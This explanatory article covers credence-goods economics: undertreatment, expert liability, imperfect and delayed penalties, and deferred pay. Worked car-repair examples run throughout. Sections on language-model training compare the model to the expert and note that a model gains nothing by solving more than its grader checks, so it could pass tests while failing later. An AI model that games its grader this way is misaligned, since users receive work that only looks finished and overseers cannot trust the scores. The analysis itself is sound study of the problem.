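# Undertreatment, expert liability and delayed outcome checks in AI training

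## What is a credence good, and what counts as undertreatment?

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. Car repair is the standard example. A driver whose car will not run cannot tell whether it needs only oil or a new engine. The mechanic can find out, and also sells the repair. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists medical treatment, taxi rides in an unknown city and the provision of software among the other prime examples.

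Credence goods are the third category in a classification that sorts goods by when the buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates the distinction he drew four years earlier between search and experience qualities. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they pay, but they can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after buying the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer may be unable to judge even then. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace fraud in these markets to the customer's lack of expertise together with the saving from having one firm both diagnose and repair. The bundling matters as much as the lack of expertise, because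 a mechanic who only diagnosed, for a fixed fee, would gain nothing by recommending the wrong repair.

According to Chiu and Karni, the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. This is because a credence good gains no value for the buyer once its quality suffices, whereas more quality always makes an experience good worth more. A car with a needless new engine gets its owner to work just as well as a car with fresh oil.

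Economists also use "credence good" for goods whose buyers know what they want but observe neither what they get nor its benefit. Dulleck and colleagues mention organic food and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. Tuna can be an experience good in its taste and a credence good in how it was caught. Research on expert fraud mostly uses the repair-shop sense, in which the buyer eventually finds out whether the problem has gone away.

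### Three kinds of fraud

A mechanic who knows more than the driver can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means providing a cheap treatment that does not solve the customer's problem, such as adding oil when the car needs a new engine. Overtreatment means providing an expensive treatment when a cheap one would have worked, such as replacing the engine when the car only needs oil. Overcharging means billing for a more expensive treatment than the one provided, such as adding the oil the car needs but charging for a new engine.

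Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, while overcharging only moves money from driver to garage, at least until drivers who fear padded bills begin to put off repairs. Overcharging also has the simplest remedy, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the standard survey of the field, opens with this folk advice. It relies on what economists call verifiability, the customer's ability to observe and prove which treatment the mechanic gave. With verifiability, a mechanic cannot bill for an engine after only adding oil. Most drivers can tell from the old part only that it was replaced, though an expert may also see that it was sound.

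These definitions assume that the expert knows the right answer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a mechanic can tell how severe the problem is by performing a diagnosis, and they deliberately set aside differences in skill and diagnostic effort. Their model covers the expert who could have solved the problem but found it cheaper not to. It does not cover an honest mechanic who misreads the fault, though he also leaves the driver with a dead car.

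### The payoff table

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reduce the customer's side of the matter to four cells. A customer has the major problem with probability *h* and the minor one with probability 1 − *h*. The cheap treatment costs the expert *c* and fixes only the minor problem; the expensive treatment costs *C* and fixes either. A solved problem is worth *v* to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. With the car filled in, the customer's benefit before paying the bill is:

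| | Car needs oil (minor problem) | Car needs a new engine (major problem) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanic adds oil (cheap treatment)** | *v* | 0 |
| **Mechanic fits a new engine (expensive treatment)** | *v* | *v* |

Undertreatment is in the top right cell and overtreatment is in the bottom left. Overcharging has no cell because it changes the price but not the treatment.

The customer is satisfied in three of the four cells. If the car runs, the driver can rule out only undertreatment. The mechanic may have added oil to a car that needed oil, replaced an engine that needed replacing, or replaced one that did not. If the car still does not run, the driver learns that it needed a new engine and that the mechanic only added oil.

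The same asymmetry appears over many customers. A mechanic who adds oil to every car returns a share *h* of them broken. An honest mechanic and one who replaces every engine both return every car working. Counting breakdowns will therefore expose a habitual undertreater, but it cannot distinguish a habitual overtreater from an honest mechanic, no matter how long the count continues.

Undertreatment gets noticed and overtreatment does not, but that does not make undertreatment the costlier fraud. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, an expert who always sells the cheap treatment causes an expected loss of *h*(*v* − *C* + *c*) per customer, and one who always sells the expensive treatment causes an expected loss of (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*). Suppose oil costs $50 (*c*), an engine costs $3,000 (*C*), a working car is worth $8,000 to its owner (*v*), and one broken car in ten needs the engine (*h*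 = 0.1). Universal undertreatment then loses an average of $505 per customer, and universal overtreatment loses $2,655. Each undertreated driver's case, however, loses more value ($5,050) than each overtreated driver's case ($2,950).

### Why liability fits undertreatment

A liability rule needs an event to trigger it, and undertreatment provides one. If a garage does too little, the car does not run and the driver knows it. If the driver can also prove it, a court can make the garage pay. Dulleck and Kerschbamer model the strictest form of this rule by assuming that the expert cannot provide the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one, which rules out undertreatment by definition. They note that warranties give experts a similar incentive not to undertreat.

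Overtreatment produces no such event. The driver who was sold a needless engine has a car that runs, so he has no complaint and nothing to show a judge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer infer that institutional arrangements cannot rule out overtreatment, which is a little stronger than their own examples allow. One of those examples is the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which stops doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe. This changes the expert's motive before the sale, whereas liability penalizes a bad result afterward.

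Most of the field evidence on expert fraud concerns overtreatment and overcharging, but this does not show that undertreatment is rare. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review an experiment in which one patient visited 180 Swiss dentists and 50 of them recommended treatment he did not need. They also report that about 45% of the taxi drivers in one sample took at least a short detour, while 11% overcharged. Neither design could have detected much undertreatment. The dental patient needed no treatment, so no dentist could treat him too little, and a taxi passenger who pays on arrival has already been taken the whole way. An experiment on car repair that Chiu and Karni cite did allow for both errors, and the investigator found prescriptions of too little service as well as too much.

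### Failure noticed at once

The table does not account for time. The payoffs come right after the treatment and the game ends, so a driver who gets the wrong repair finds out immediately that the car doesn't work. Later in the same survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that an insufficiently repaired item may work for some time before problems develop. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a leaking car cooler. If a mechanic replaces only the gasket, the cooler may hold for some days and then start to leak again. During those days the driver is undertreated but satisfied, an outcome the table doesn't include.

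Delay also makes a failure weaker evidence of undertreatment. In the table, a zero can have only one cause, but real failures can have others. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a wisdom tooth that may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so a toothache need not mean that the dentist left out a necessary treatment. The longer the gap between treatment and trouble, the more time there is for causes unrelated to the expert to arise.

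Another, milder simplification is that the table gives an undertreated customer the same zero payoff as one who never visited a garage. This is about right for a car that will not start, but often wrong for an illness. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede, leaving a cancerous growth untreated is very different from leaving a benign one. They argue that richer payoffs would add notation without changing their results. They do not claim the same about timing, and they treat late failure as a real obstacle to strict liability.

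### How reward trains a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, can be in the same position as the mechanic. A user describes a problem, and the model both works out what the problem requires and supplies it. In the relevant part of training, a number called the reward shapes the model's behaviour, rather than profit on the repair.

Developers first train a language model to predict each next piece of text in a large body of text, mostly from the web. All later training is called post-training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and it includes training by reward. Training by reward runs in a loop, and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the simplest case. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a grader scores each one, here with a 1 if it is correct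 and a 0 otherwise. An update then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make highly scored outputs more likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts. The goal is to find the parameters that maximise the expected value of *r*(*x*, *y*), the grader's score for the model's output *y* to a prompt *x*.

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list of dates, and three of eight attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375. A common form of update compares each attempt's score with that average. It makes the three passing programs, which scored 0.625 above the average, more likely, and the five failing ones, which scored 0.375 below it, less likely. Developers usually limit the size of each update to keep training stable. The procedure doesn't require the model to want the reward or know that it exists. Unlike a mechanic who cheats for money, the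 model has an "incentive" only in the sense that training leads it to produce the kinds of output the grader has scored highly.

The grader is the person, program or model that turns an output into a reward. In human-preference training, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, people compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to get a higher predicted score. In training on automatic tests, a program checks each output, and the result is the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the examples of running code against unit tests (small checks that a given input produces the right result) and comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

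Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use another model to grade the answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses this case. It describes exact checks in mathematics and code as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model being trained. That description fits a sum with a known answer better than it fits a program, because a handful of unit tests covers only the inputs somebody thought to write down.

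In each of these set-ups, the grader uses the prompt, the output and sometimes a reference answer, and scores the output as soon as it is complete. Two date-sorting programs that both pass the tests therefore get the same score, and the update reinforces them equally, even if one will fail the first time it has to handle a leap year.

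## Why does liability remove undertreatment in the standard model?

A mechanic who can charge as much for a cheap repair as for an expensive one has a reason to make the cheap one. Similarly, a language model in training gains nothing by solving more of a problem than its grader checks. The standard economic model of expert fraud, set out in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey, gives exact conditions under which the mechanic will undertreat. If nothing constrains him, he undertreats every driver whose car has a serious fault, but under a liability rule he undertreats nobody. The rule excludes undertreatment by definition, so the main thing left to prove is that he does not turn to some other wasteful fraud instead.

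### The model

The payoffs and symbols are the same as in the previous section's table. The chance of a major problem is *h*, the value of a solved problem is *v*, and the costs of the cheap and the expensive treatment are *c* and *C*. Each visit to an expert also costs the customer *d*, whether or not a treatment follows. This diagnosis cost covers his time and travel and a fair fee for the examination. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that *v* exceeds *C* + *d*, so even a major problem is worth fixing.

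The game runs as follows:

1. Each expert posts a price *p* for the cheap treatment and a price *P* for the expensive one, and does not bargain.
2. The customer sees the prices and decides whether to visit an expert, and which one.
3. Chance determines whether the problem is major or minor.
4. The expert diagnoses the problem correctly and recommends a treatment.
5. The customer accepts or rejects the recommendation.
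6. The expert provides a treatment and charges for the one he recommended.

Nothing so far forces the expert to recommend the treatment the customer needs, or to provide the treatment he recommended. He cares only about money and can serve any number of customers. When two options pay him equally, he chooses the right treatment, as he would if he slightly disliked cheating.

Under liability, the expert cannot provide the cheap treatment if the customer needs the expensive one. Verifiability stops him from charging for the expensive treatment if he has provided the cheap one.

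There are also two assumptions about customers. Homogeneity means that all customers have the same *h* and the same *v*. Commitment means that a customer who has heard an expert's recommendation must be treated by that expert.

Dulleck and colleagues chose convenient numbers for a laboratory experiment in which 936 students played versions of this game as buyers and sellers. A solved problem was worth 10, the two treatments cost 2 and 6, half of all problems were major, and a diagnosis cost nothing. With these numbers, suppose that a garage posts a price of 3 for oil and 7 for an engine. Its profit on one driver depends on what it does and what it bills:

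| | Bills for oil (3) | Bills for an engine (7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds oil (costs 2)** | 1 | 5 |
| **Fits an engine (costs 6)** | −3 | 1 |

The entries are the same whether the car needs oil or an engine, because the garage's costs depend on the work it does, not on what is wrong with the car.

### With neither liability nor verifiability

When neither restriction applies, the mechanic can choose any cell of the table. He earns the most, 5, in the top right cell, where he adds oil and bills for an engine, so he does this to every driver. Different posted prices would change how much he earns but not his choice, because providing the cheaper treatment and charging the higher price is always most profitable.

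Drivers in the model can work this out before they leave home. A driver who visits the garage will pay the higher price and get oil, which fixes his car only if the fault is minor. His expected gain is therefore

(1 − *h*)*v* − *P* − *d*,

or 5 − *P* in the example. At a price of 7 he expects to lose 2, so he stays away. To get any customers at all, garages have to charge what oil alone is worth to a driver who does not know whether he needs it.

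How far the price falls depends on competition. A garage without rivals charges (1 − *h*)*v* − *d*, which is 5, and keeps the whole surplus of 3. Two or more garages undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of the oil, which is 2, and the surplus of 3 goes to the driver. In both cases every customer pays the same price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer state in their Proposition 4 that the expert always provides the cheap treatment at a constant price, and that no equilibrium exists in which experts serve customers efficiently.

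A mechanic cannot solve this problem by promising honest repairs. Suppose he posts a price of 6 and promises to fit an engine whenever a car needs one. Once a driver has agreed to pay, fitting the engine earns the mechanic nothing, while adding oil earns him 4. Drivers know this, so they value his offer at 5, like any other, and refuse to pay 6.

The waste comes from repairs that nobody makes. Spending another 4 on a car with a major fault would have produced a working car worth 10, a gain of 6. Half of customers have such a fault, so the average loss is 3 per customer. The driver knows, however, that he is paying 2 for an even chance of a working car.

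Trade continues only as long as oil alone is worth its cost. The most a driver will pay is (1 − *h*)*v* − *d*, and no garage will sell below *c*, so the market stays open only if

*v* ≥ (*c* + *d*)/(1 − *h*).

With *v* = 10, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0, this requires 1 − *h* to be at least 0.2. If more than 80% of broken cars need an engine, a can of oil is worth less than 2 to the average driver, and the market closes. At *h* = 0.9, oil costs 2 and is worth only 1. An honest garage could still create a surplus of 4.4 per customer, because the right repairs would cost 5.6 on average and be worth 10. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this breakdown with George Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model, in which buyers who cannot judge quality will not pay enough for good products to be sold.

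These customers still have some protection in the model, because they can prove whether the expert provided any treatment at all. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that if customers couldn't prove this, the expert would do nothing and send a bill, and the market would close no matter how much customers valued a repair.

The result also depends on the treatments differing in cost. If oil and engines cost the garage the same, it would have no reason to undertreat and would repair every car properly. Any difference gives it an incentive to undertreat, because the bill is the same either way. The loss to customers can be far greater than the saving to the expert. If an engine cost 2.10 in the example, undertreatment would save the mechanic 0.10 and forgo a net gain of 9.90. A mechanic who disliked cheating even a little would make the proper repair in that case, but he might not if the saving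 were 4.

When neither liability nor verifiability applied, people in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues traded more and undertreated less than theory predicted. Unlike in the example, buyer and seller each received 1.6 if they did not trade. Together they could earn 3.2 without trading but only 3 by trading with undertreatment, so theory predicted no trade. Buyers traded in 45% of cases. Sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive one, compared with a predicted 100%, and 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

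The buyers also showed less foresight than the model's drivers. They earned 1.00 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. They learned mainly from bad experiences. In the conditions without liability, 57% traded again in the round after a sufficient treatment, but only 32% after an insufficient one. Undertreatment therefore occurs in practice where the model predicts it, but less often than predicted, and it harms customers who did not expect it.

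### With liability alone

Now suppose that liability holds but verifiability does not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's Lemma 2 covers this case, and it follows from the same table.

When a driver's car needs an engine, liability removes the top row, so the mechanic has to fit one. He can still choose what to bill, and he bills for an engine.

If the car needs only oil, the mechanic can still choose either treatment. The driver cannot tell which one he received, so the mechanic can bill for an engine whether or not he fits one. Fitting an engine would cost him 4 more than adding oil and bring in no extra money, so overtreatment is never worthwhile, whatever prices he has posted. He adds oil, which is the right treatment, and bills for an engine.

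Both drivers leave with a working car, and both pay the higher of the two posted prices. Customers foresee this too, so they compare garages only by the higher price. In effect, each garage has a single price for fixing a car, whatever the fault. A driver can choose well without knowing what either treatment costs the garage, as long as he knows that the car will run and what he will pay.

The size of that price again depends on competition. A customer who is certain of a repair will pay up to *v* − *d*, which is 10, and a garage without rivals charges exactly that. With two or more garages, the price falls to the average cost of doing the right repair,

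*c* + *h*(*C* − *c*) = 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4.

If garages charged more than 4, any one of them could lower its price slightly, take all the customers and still make a profit, but a garage charging less than 4 would lose money on the average car.

Liability thus doubles the competitive price, from 2 to 4, and drivers are better off. Before, they paid 2 for a half chance of something worth 10 and gained 3 on average. Now they pay 4 for the whole of it and gain 6. The added surplus is *h*(*v* − *C* + *c*), the same expression as the expected loss from universal undertreatment, as long as the market without liability is still open. For other values of *h* the example gives:

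| Share of major problems (*h*) | Surplus without liability | Surplus with liability | Competitive price without liability | Competitive price with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | Market closed | 4.4 | None | 5.6 |

When major problems are rare, the rule adds little because oil is usually the right treatment anyway. The rule adds most at *h* = 0.8, where the market would be about to close without it.

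A garage without rivals gets all the gain from liability. Its price rises from 5 to 10 and its profit from 3 to 6, while the driver gains nothing with or without liability. The garage benefits because liability makes its promises believable, which they were not before. In the experiment, where each buyer faced a single seller who set the prices, both sides gained from liability. Average earnings per round rose from 2.69 to 3.44 for sellers and from 1.00 to 2.12 for buyers. Trade rose from 45% to 82%, and participants achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, up from 18%.

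Competition did not have the same effect. When Dulleck and colleagues let buyers choose among four sellers but left out liability and verifiability, the average price paid fell from 7.08 to 5.35, but participants achieved only 13% of the possible gains. This matches the model, in which competition between garages changes how they and their customers divide the surplus but gives no garage a reason to install an engine.

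In theory, verifiability alone also leads to honesty, but through prices. Experts post prices with the same markup over cost on both treatments, such as 2 and 6 under competition, so they gain nothing by providing the wrong one. In the laboratory, however, with verifiability and no liability, sellers posted equal markups in only about 4% of cases, and people achieved 16% of the possible gains.

At the single price of 4, the garage earns 2 on every minor fault and loses 2 on every major one, so it would like to turn away drivers who need engines. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert who agrees to diagnose a problem also has to treat it. If the expert may send the customer away after the diagnosis, the competitive price rises to the full cost of the expensive treatment, which is 6 in the example. Customers still get the right repair, but garages now keep 2 of the surplus of 6.

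The lemma also relies on every expert having the same known costs. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang let the expert's cost of repairing a major problem be either high or low. They find that with liability alone, some major problems remain unresolved in equilibrium, even though liability forbids insufficient repairs.

### What the expert can still misreport

Liability makes the mechanic fix the car, but it doesn't make him diagnose it honestly. If a garage posts prices of 3 for oil and 7 for an engine, the mechanic tells every driver that the engine has failed, adds oil when that is enough, and charges 7. If the garage posts a single price for both, he neither gains nor loses by lying. In both cases the driver gets a working car but no reliable information about what was wrong with it, so the bill can't help him decide whether an old car is worth keeping.

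In the experiment, too, liability made undertreatment impossible but did not stop overcharging. When buyers needed only the cheap treatment and received it, sellers still charged them for the expensive one in 75% of cases, compared with 88% without liability.

Making the treatment verifiable would stop this overcharging but give the mechanic a reason to overtreat. Without verifiability, he gains nothing by overtreating because he can charge for an engine without fitting one. If the driver can check, the mechanic has to fit the engine to charge for it, and he will do so whenever the engine carries the larger markup. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that when liability and verifiability both hold, experts avoid this by posting a markup on the cheap treatment at least as large as the one on the expensive treatment.

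A false diagnosis matters more if drivers can take it to another garage. The single price of 4 makes drivers with minor faults pay for part of the repairs to other people's engines. A rival could offer to add oil for 3 and send everyone else away, and drivers with minor faults would gain by going there first. Building on a 1993 model by Asher Wolinsky, Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can split if there are at least four experts and the diagnosis cost *d* is below (*C* − *c*)(1 − *h*), which is 2 here. Some garages then sell only minor repairs, at a price of 2 in the example, and others sell major ones at 6. Drivers with major faults visit two garages and pay for two diagnoses, but nobody receives an insufficient repair, because the garage that sells only oil still cannot sell it to a driver who needs an engine.

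### Liability removes an option

In all of these variants, undertreatment does not occur because the expert cannot choose it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer draw the game as a tree of decisions. When the customer has a major problem, liability removes the branch on which the expert provides the cheap treatment, rather than making that branch less profitable.

This is why the removal of undertreatment by liability is an assumption of the model, not one of its findings. Lemma 2 starts from that assumption and proves that nothing equally wasteful replaces undertreatment, since the expert does not turn to overtreatment and customers do not stay away for fear of the bill. It also shows that competition brings the price down to the average cost of the right repair.

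The model has no court, inspector or fine, no probability that a failure comes to light, no standard of proof and no delay between the repair and the penalty. A reader therefore cannot use the theorem to work out whether a check that catches half of all bad repairs would be good enough, or one that catches nine in ten. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call real liability rules far from perfect, partly because of late failures and the difficulty of proof.

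A check that catches every failure can still allow undertreatment if the penalty is too small. Early in their survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate a market without undertreatment using a driver who pays only if his car runs. At a single price of 4, a mechanic loses 2 by fitting a needed engine, and he also loses 2 if he adds oil instead and forfeits his fee. If only 40% of cars need an engine, the average cost of the right repair falls to 3.60. At that price, he loses 2.40 by fitting a needed engine but still loses only 2 by adding oil and going unpaid. The mechanic therefore does better by undertreating, even though the driver notices every failure at once and withholds the whole fee. The liability assumption rules out that choice at any price.

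The laboratory evidence has the same limit. Sellers under liability could not provide an insufficient treatment, so the rise from 18% to 84% of the possible gains measures how well people trade when undertreatment is impossible. This is good evidence that the rest of the lemma works with real people, who might have stayed suspicious or set prices too high for trade. It does not show how they would behave if sellers could undertreat but risked a penalty.

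A single price for every problem can also occur whether experts undertreat everybody or nobody. In the example, competing garages charge 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. If the market settled at 4 and the liability rule then disappeared, a mechanic could add oil to every car and earn 2 each time. The same risk applies to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's illustration of Lemma 2. They cite health maintenance organisations, American organisations that provide medical care to their members for a fixed charge, as experts who should supply the cheapest sufficient treatment. Later in the survey they report complaints that these organisations often give inexpensive treatment where patients need expensive treatment, and add that some of the organisations have sought and obtained relief from liability. The complaints do not prove undertreatment because, as the survey notes, a provider that avoids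 unnecessary care will also prescribe the cheap treatment more often than patients are used to.

Models in this literature commonly treat liability as removing the expert's option to undertreat. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, observe that earlier work on credence goods mostly either gives liability no role or uses it only to prevent insufficient service. In their own model, the expert can undertreat, the customer can verify the resulting loss with some probability, and the expert pays damages if the loss is verified. The probability of proof and the size of the damages can therefore be too low to deter undertreatment.

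## Can liability still work when failures appear late or cannot be proved?

In the standard model, liability makes it impossible for the mechanic to choose a bad repair. Under real liability rules he can still choose one, and he pays for it afterwards only if the repair fails, somebody can prove it was his fault and he still has the money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that late failures make this difficult. Liability has to last long enough to cover poor repairs that hold for a while, but a longer period also covers breakdowns that the mechanic did not cause. A driver who expects full compensation for any breakdown during that period also has no incentive to look after the car.

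Liability is even harder to apply to medical treatment. Many illnesses have no sufficient treatment, and with others success is partly chance, so a patient may stay ill although the doctor did everything right. Failure can also be hard to prove, because patients know whether they are in pain but a court cannot measure it. A patient may therefore invent a failure to win compensation, and a doctor may claim a success she knows she did not achieve.

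If we replace the prohibition with a penalty, we can include these obstacles in the model and calculate how large the penalty would have to be.

### A penalty instead of a prohibition

Imperfect liability is a penalty, *F*, that follows failure only with some probability, after some delay and up to some limit. The garage pays *F* with probability *q*₁ if it undertreated the car and *q*₀ if it made the proper repair. The probability *q*₁ is below 1 because some bad repairs hold and some drivers cannot prove their case, while *q*₀ is above 0 because some good repairs are followed by a breakdown that looks like the mechanic's fault. *F* could be a court award, the cost of a free second repair under a warranty, or the business the garage loses when other drivers hear about the failure.

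Take a driver whose car needs an engine and who will pay the same price *P* whichever treatment he gets. The mechanic's expected profit is

*P* − *C* − *q*₀*F* if he fits the engine, and

*P* − *c* − *q*₁*F* if he adds oil.

Honesty pays at least as well as undertreatment when

(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*F* ≥ *C* − *c*.

The left side is the extra penalty the mechanic can expect if he undertreats, and the right side is the cost he saves. In the running example he saves 4, so if *q*₁ is 0.5 and *q*₀ is 0.1, the penalty must be at least 10.

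The driver who pays only if his car runs is a special case in which *q*₁ is 1, *q*₀ is 0 and *F* is the fee. The fee therefore has to be at least 4, which is why the fee of 3.60 in the earlier example was too low.

Deterrence depends on the difference between an undertreater's probability of being penalised and an honest mechanic's, so detecting undertreatment is not enough by itself. A court that penalises 90% of undertreaters and 50% of honest mechanics needs the same penalty of 10 as one that penalises 50% and 10%. If the two probabilities are equal, no penalty is large enough to deter undertreatment. A grader that shares the errors of the AI model it grades may come close to that case.

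False blame costs money even when deterrence works. At a penalty of 10 and a *q*₀ of 0.1, an honest garage loses 1 per car on average. Competing garages pass this on, so the price of a repair rises from 4 to 5. Drivers get the money back on average if the penalty goes to them as damages, but not if it goes to the state as a fine. With the less accurate court, an honest garage would lose 5 per car, and the price would be 9.

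Delay weakens the penalty further. Suppose the garage has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a loss of 1 in the next period matters as much to it now as an immediate loss of 0.9. A penalty that arrives after *T* periods then deters only if

0.9^*T* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*F* ≥ *C* − *c*.

After five periods the discount factor is 0.59, and the penalty has to rise from 10 to about 17. Even a patient garage would discount a later penalty in the same way if it had a one-in-ten chance of going out of business in each period, since it might never have to pay.

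Now suppose the garage can lose at most 12, because that is all it owns or because the law caps damages. An immediate penalty of 12 is enough to deter undertreatment. Five periods later, the same penalty has a present value of 7.1. Undertreatment then raises the garage's expected penalty cost by only 2.8, which is less than the 4 it saves, so the mechanic adds oil. A penalty of 12 still deters undertreatment in this example if it is delayed by one period, but not if it is delayed by two.

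### How long should the penalty window be?

The penalty window is the period after delivery in which a failure still counts against the expert. With a longer window, a garage is liable for more of its bad repairs that hold for a while, but also for more breakdowns it did not cause.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose that an undertreated car that still runs has a 30% chance of failing in each period, and that a properly repaired one has a 5% chance. Every failure inside the window triggers the penalty. Leaving discounting aside for the moment, a mechanic who saves 4 by undertreating faces these figures:

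| Window (periods) | Undertreated cars that fail (*q*₁) | Properly repaired cars that fail (*q*₀) | Smallest penalty that deters | Average penalty per honest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 88% | 26% | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 99% | 46% | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 24 | Almost 100% | 71% | 13.7 | 9.7 |

The required penalty falls as the window lengthens to six periods, then rises. By the seventh period, most undertreated cars have already failed. In that period, 3.5% of undertreated cars fail for the first time, compared with 3.7% of properly repaired cars, so including it in the window would increase an honest mechanic's chance of being penalized slightly more than a dishonest one's.

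A window of six periods is not always best, however, because every extension raises the cost of false blame. A garage that can lose 12 needs only two periods, which costs honest garages about half as much as six. A garage that can lose only 7 needs between four and nine periods. Poorer experts therefore need longer windows, and the honest ones pay more often for accidents.

Discounting favours shorter windows if the garage pays what it owes only when the window closes. With the discount factor of 0.9, the smallest penalty that deters is then 10.6, with a window of four periods.

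The penalty needed also depends on how the customer behaves. In the earlier case, where *q*₁ is 0.5 and *q*₀ is 0.1, suppose that compensated drivers stop checking their oil. If this raises *q*₀ to 0.25 and leaves *q*₁ unchanged, the penalty has to rise from 10 to 16. Paying the driver only part of what the garage loses would give him a reason to take care, but it would also weaken his reason to report and prove a failure.

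### Deferred pay

A customer can avoid having to collect a penalty by holding back part of the fee until it is clear that the repair worked. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, analyse when delaying payment is worthwhile. Inderst and Opp (2019) give the derivation in an earlier version, a discussion paper with the same title.

In their model, a principal hires an agent, who chooses once between a careful action and a careless one that costs him less. The principal cannot see the choice, but evidence about it arrives over time. The principal can withhold the agent's pay but cannot fine him. The agent is also less patient than the principal, so delaying his pay makes it more expensive to reward him.

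When the evidence consists of failures, the most favourable record an agent can have at time *t* is that nothing has failed yet. The value of that record depends on how often careless work would have produced it too. If *S*ₕ(*t*) is the chance that careful work survives to time *t* without failure, and *S*ₗ(*t*) is the chance that careless work does, the informativeness of waiting until *t* is

*I*(*t*) = 1 − *S*ₗ(*t*)/*S*ₕ(*t*).

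This is 0 when careless work survives as often as careful work, and it approaches 1 as survival becomes proof of care. The expected reward needed to motivate the agent, measured at its value to him, is the extra cost of care divided by *I*(*t*). Better evidence therefore makes the reward cheaper, while delay makes each unit of it dearer for the principal to provide. If the reward the agent needs is already generous enough for him to accept the job, the principal should wait until

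growth rate of *I*(*t*) = agent's discount rate − principal's discount rate.

Before that date, waiting a little longer improves the evidence by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of paying, and after that date by a smaller percentage.

In one of their examples, careful work fails at a rate of 1 per unit of time and careless work at a rate of 2, so *I*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*t*). If the unit is a year and the agent's annual discount rate is 10 percentage points higher than the principal's, it is best to pay after 2.4 years. If the gap is 20 points, it is best to pay after 1.8 years. Only the difference between the two discount rates matters here. If they were equal, delaying payment would cost nothing, and the principal would wait for all the evidence.

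If an agent has good alternatives, the principal has to pay him well anyway. The larger reward can then partly replace better evidence, so payment comes sooner on average. The best contract may also split the payment between an early date, to make the job worth taking, and a late one, to keep the agent careful. The more tempted the agent is to cut corners, the later payment comes.

In this theory, more time never makes the evidence worse, because the principal can ignore whatever arrives late. But in the table of penalty windows, a window of 24 periods was much worse than one of six, because a simple window treats a failure in period 20 exactly like one in period 1. A rule that gave late failures less weight, or none, could keep the window open without adding to false blame.

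Deferred pay suits an expert who owns little, because the customer already holds the money at stake. But the garage still has to buy the engine before it is paid, and trust the customer to pay if the car keeps running. Inderst and Opp assume that the principal can commit to the contract. They also assume the evidence is verifiable, so their result covers late failures but not failures that nobody can prove.

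### Uncertain diagnoses and larger penalties

If failures are hard to prove, a larger penalty can make up for the lower chance that the expert will have to pay it. Chen and colleagues find that damages far above the customer's loss sometimes serve customers and experts best. Any penalty above the minimum works equally well if a mechanic knows that the car needs an engine, but the exact size matters if the mechanic is unsure.

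Suppose that the diagnosis leaves him believing that the car needs an engine with probability *p*. Fitting one costs 4 more than adding oil and is worth 10 to the driver if the fault is major, so it is the right choice when *p* is at least 0.4. The mechanic compares the cost of 4 with the expected penalty he avoids, which is *p*(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*F*. With *q*₁ at 0.5 and *q*₀ at 0.1 as before, he acts as follows:

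| Penalty (*F*) | He fits an engine if the chance of a major fault is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 83% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 50 | 20% |

A penalty of 10 keeps a mechanic honest when he is sure of the diagnosis, but it is far too small when he has any doubt, and he will then add oil. A penalty of 25 gives the right result because the extra expected penalty, 0.4 × 25, equals the driver's loss of 10. At 50, the mechanic overtreats instead, fitting engines in cars that have only a 20% chance of needing them. A garage that can lose at most 12 will undertreat many drivers who probably need an engine, although 12 is enough to deter it when it is sure.

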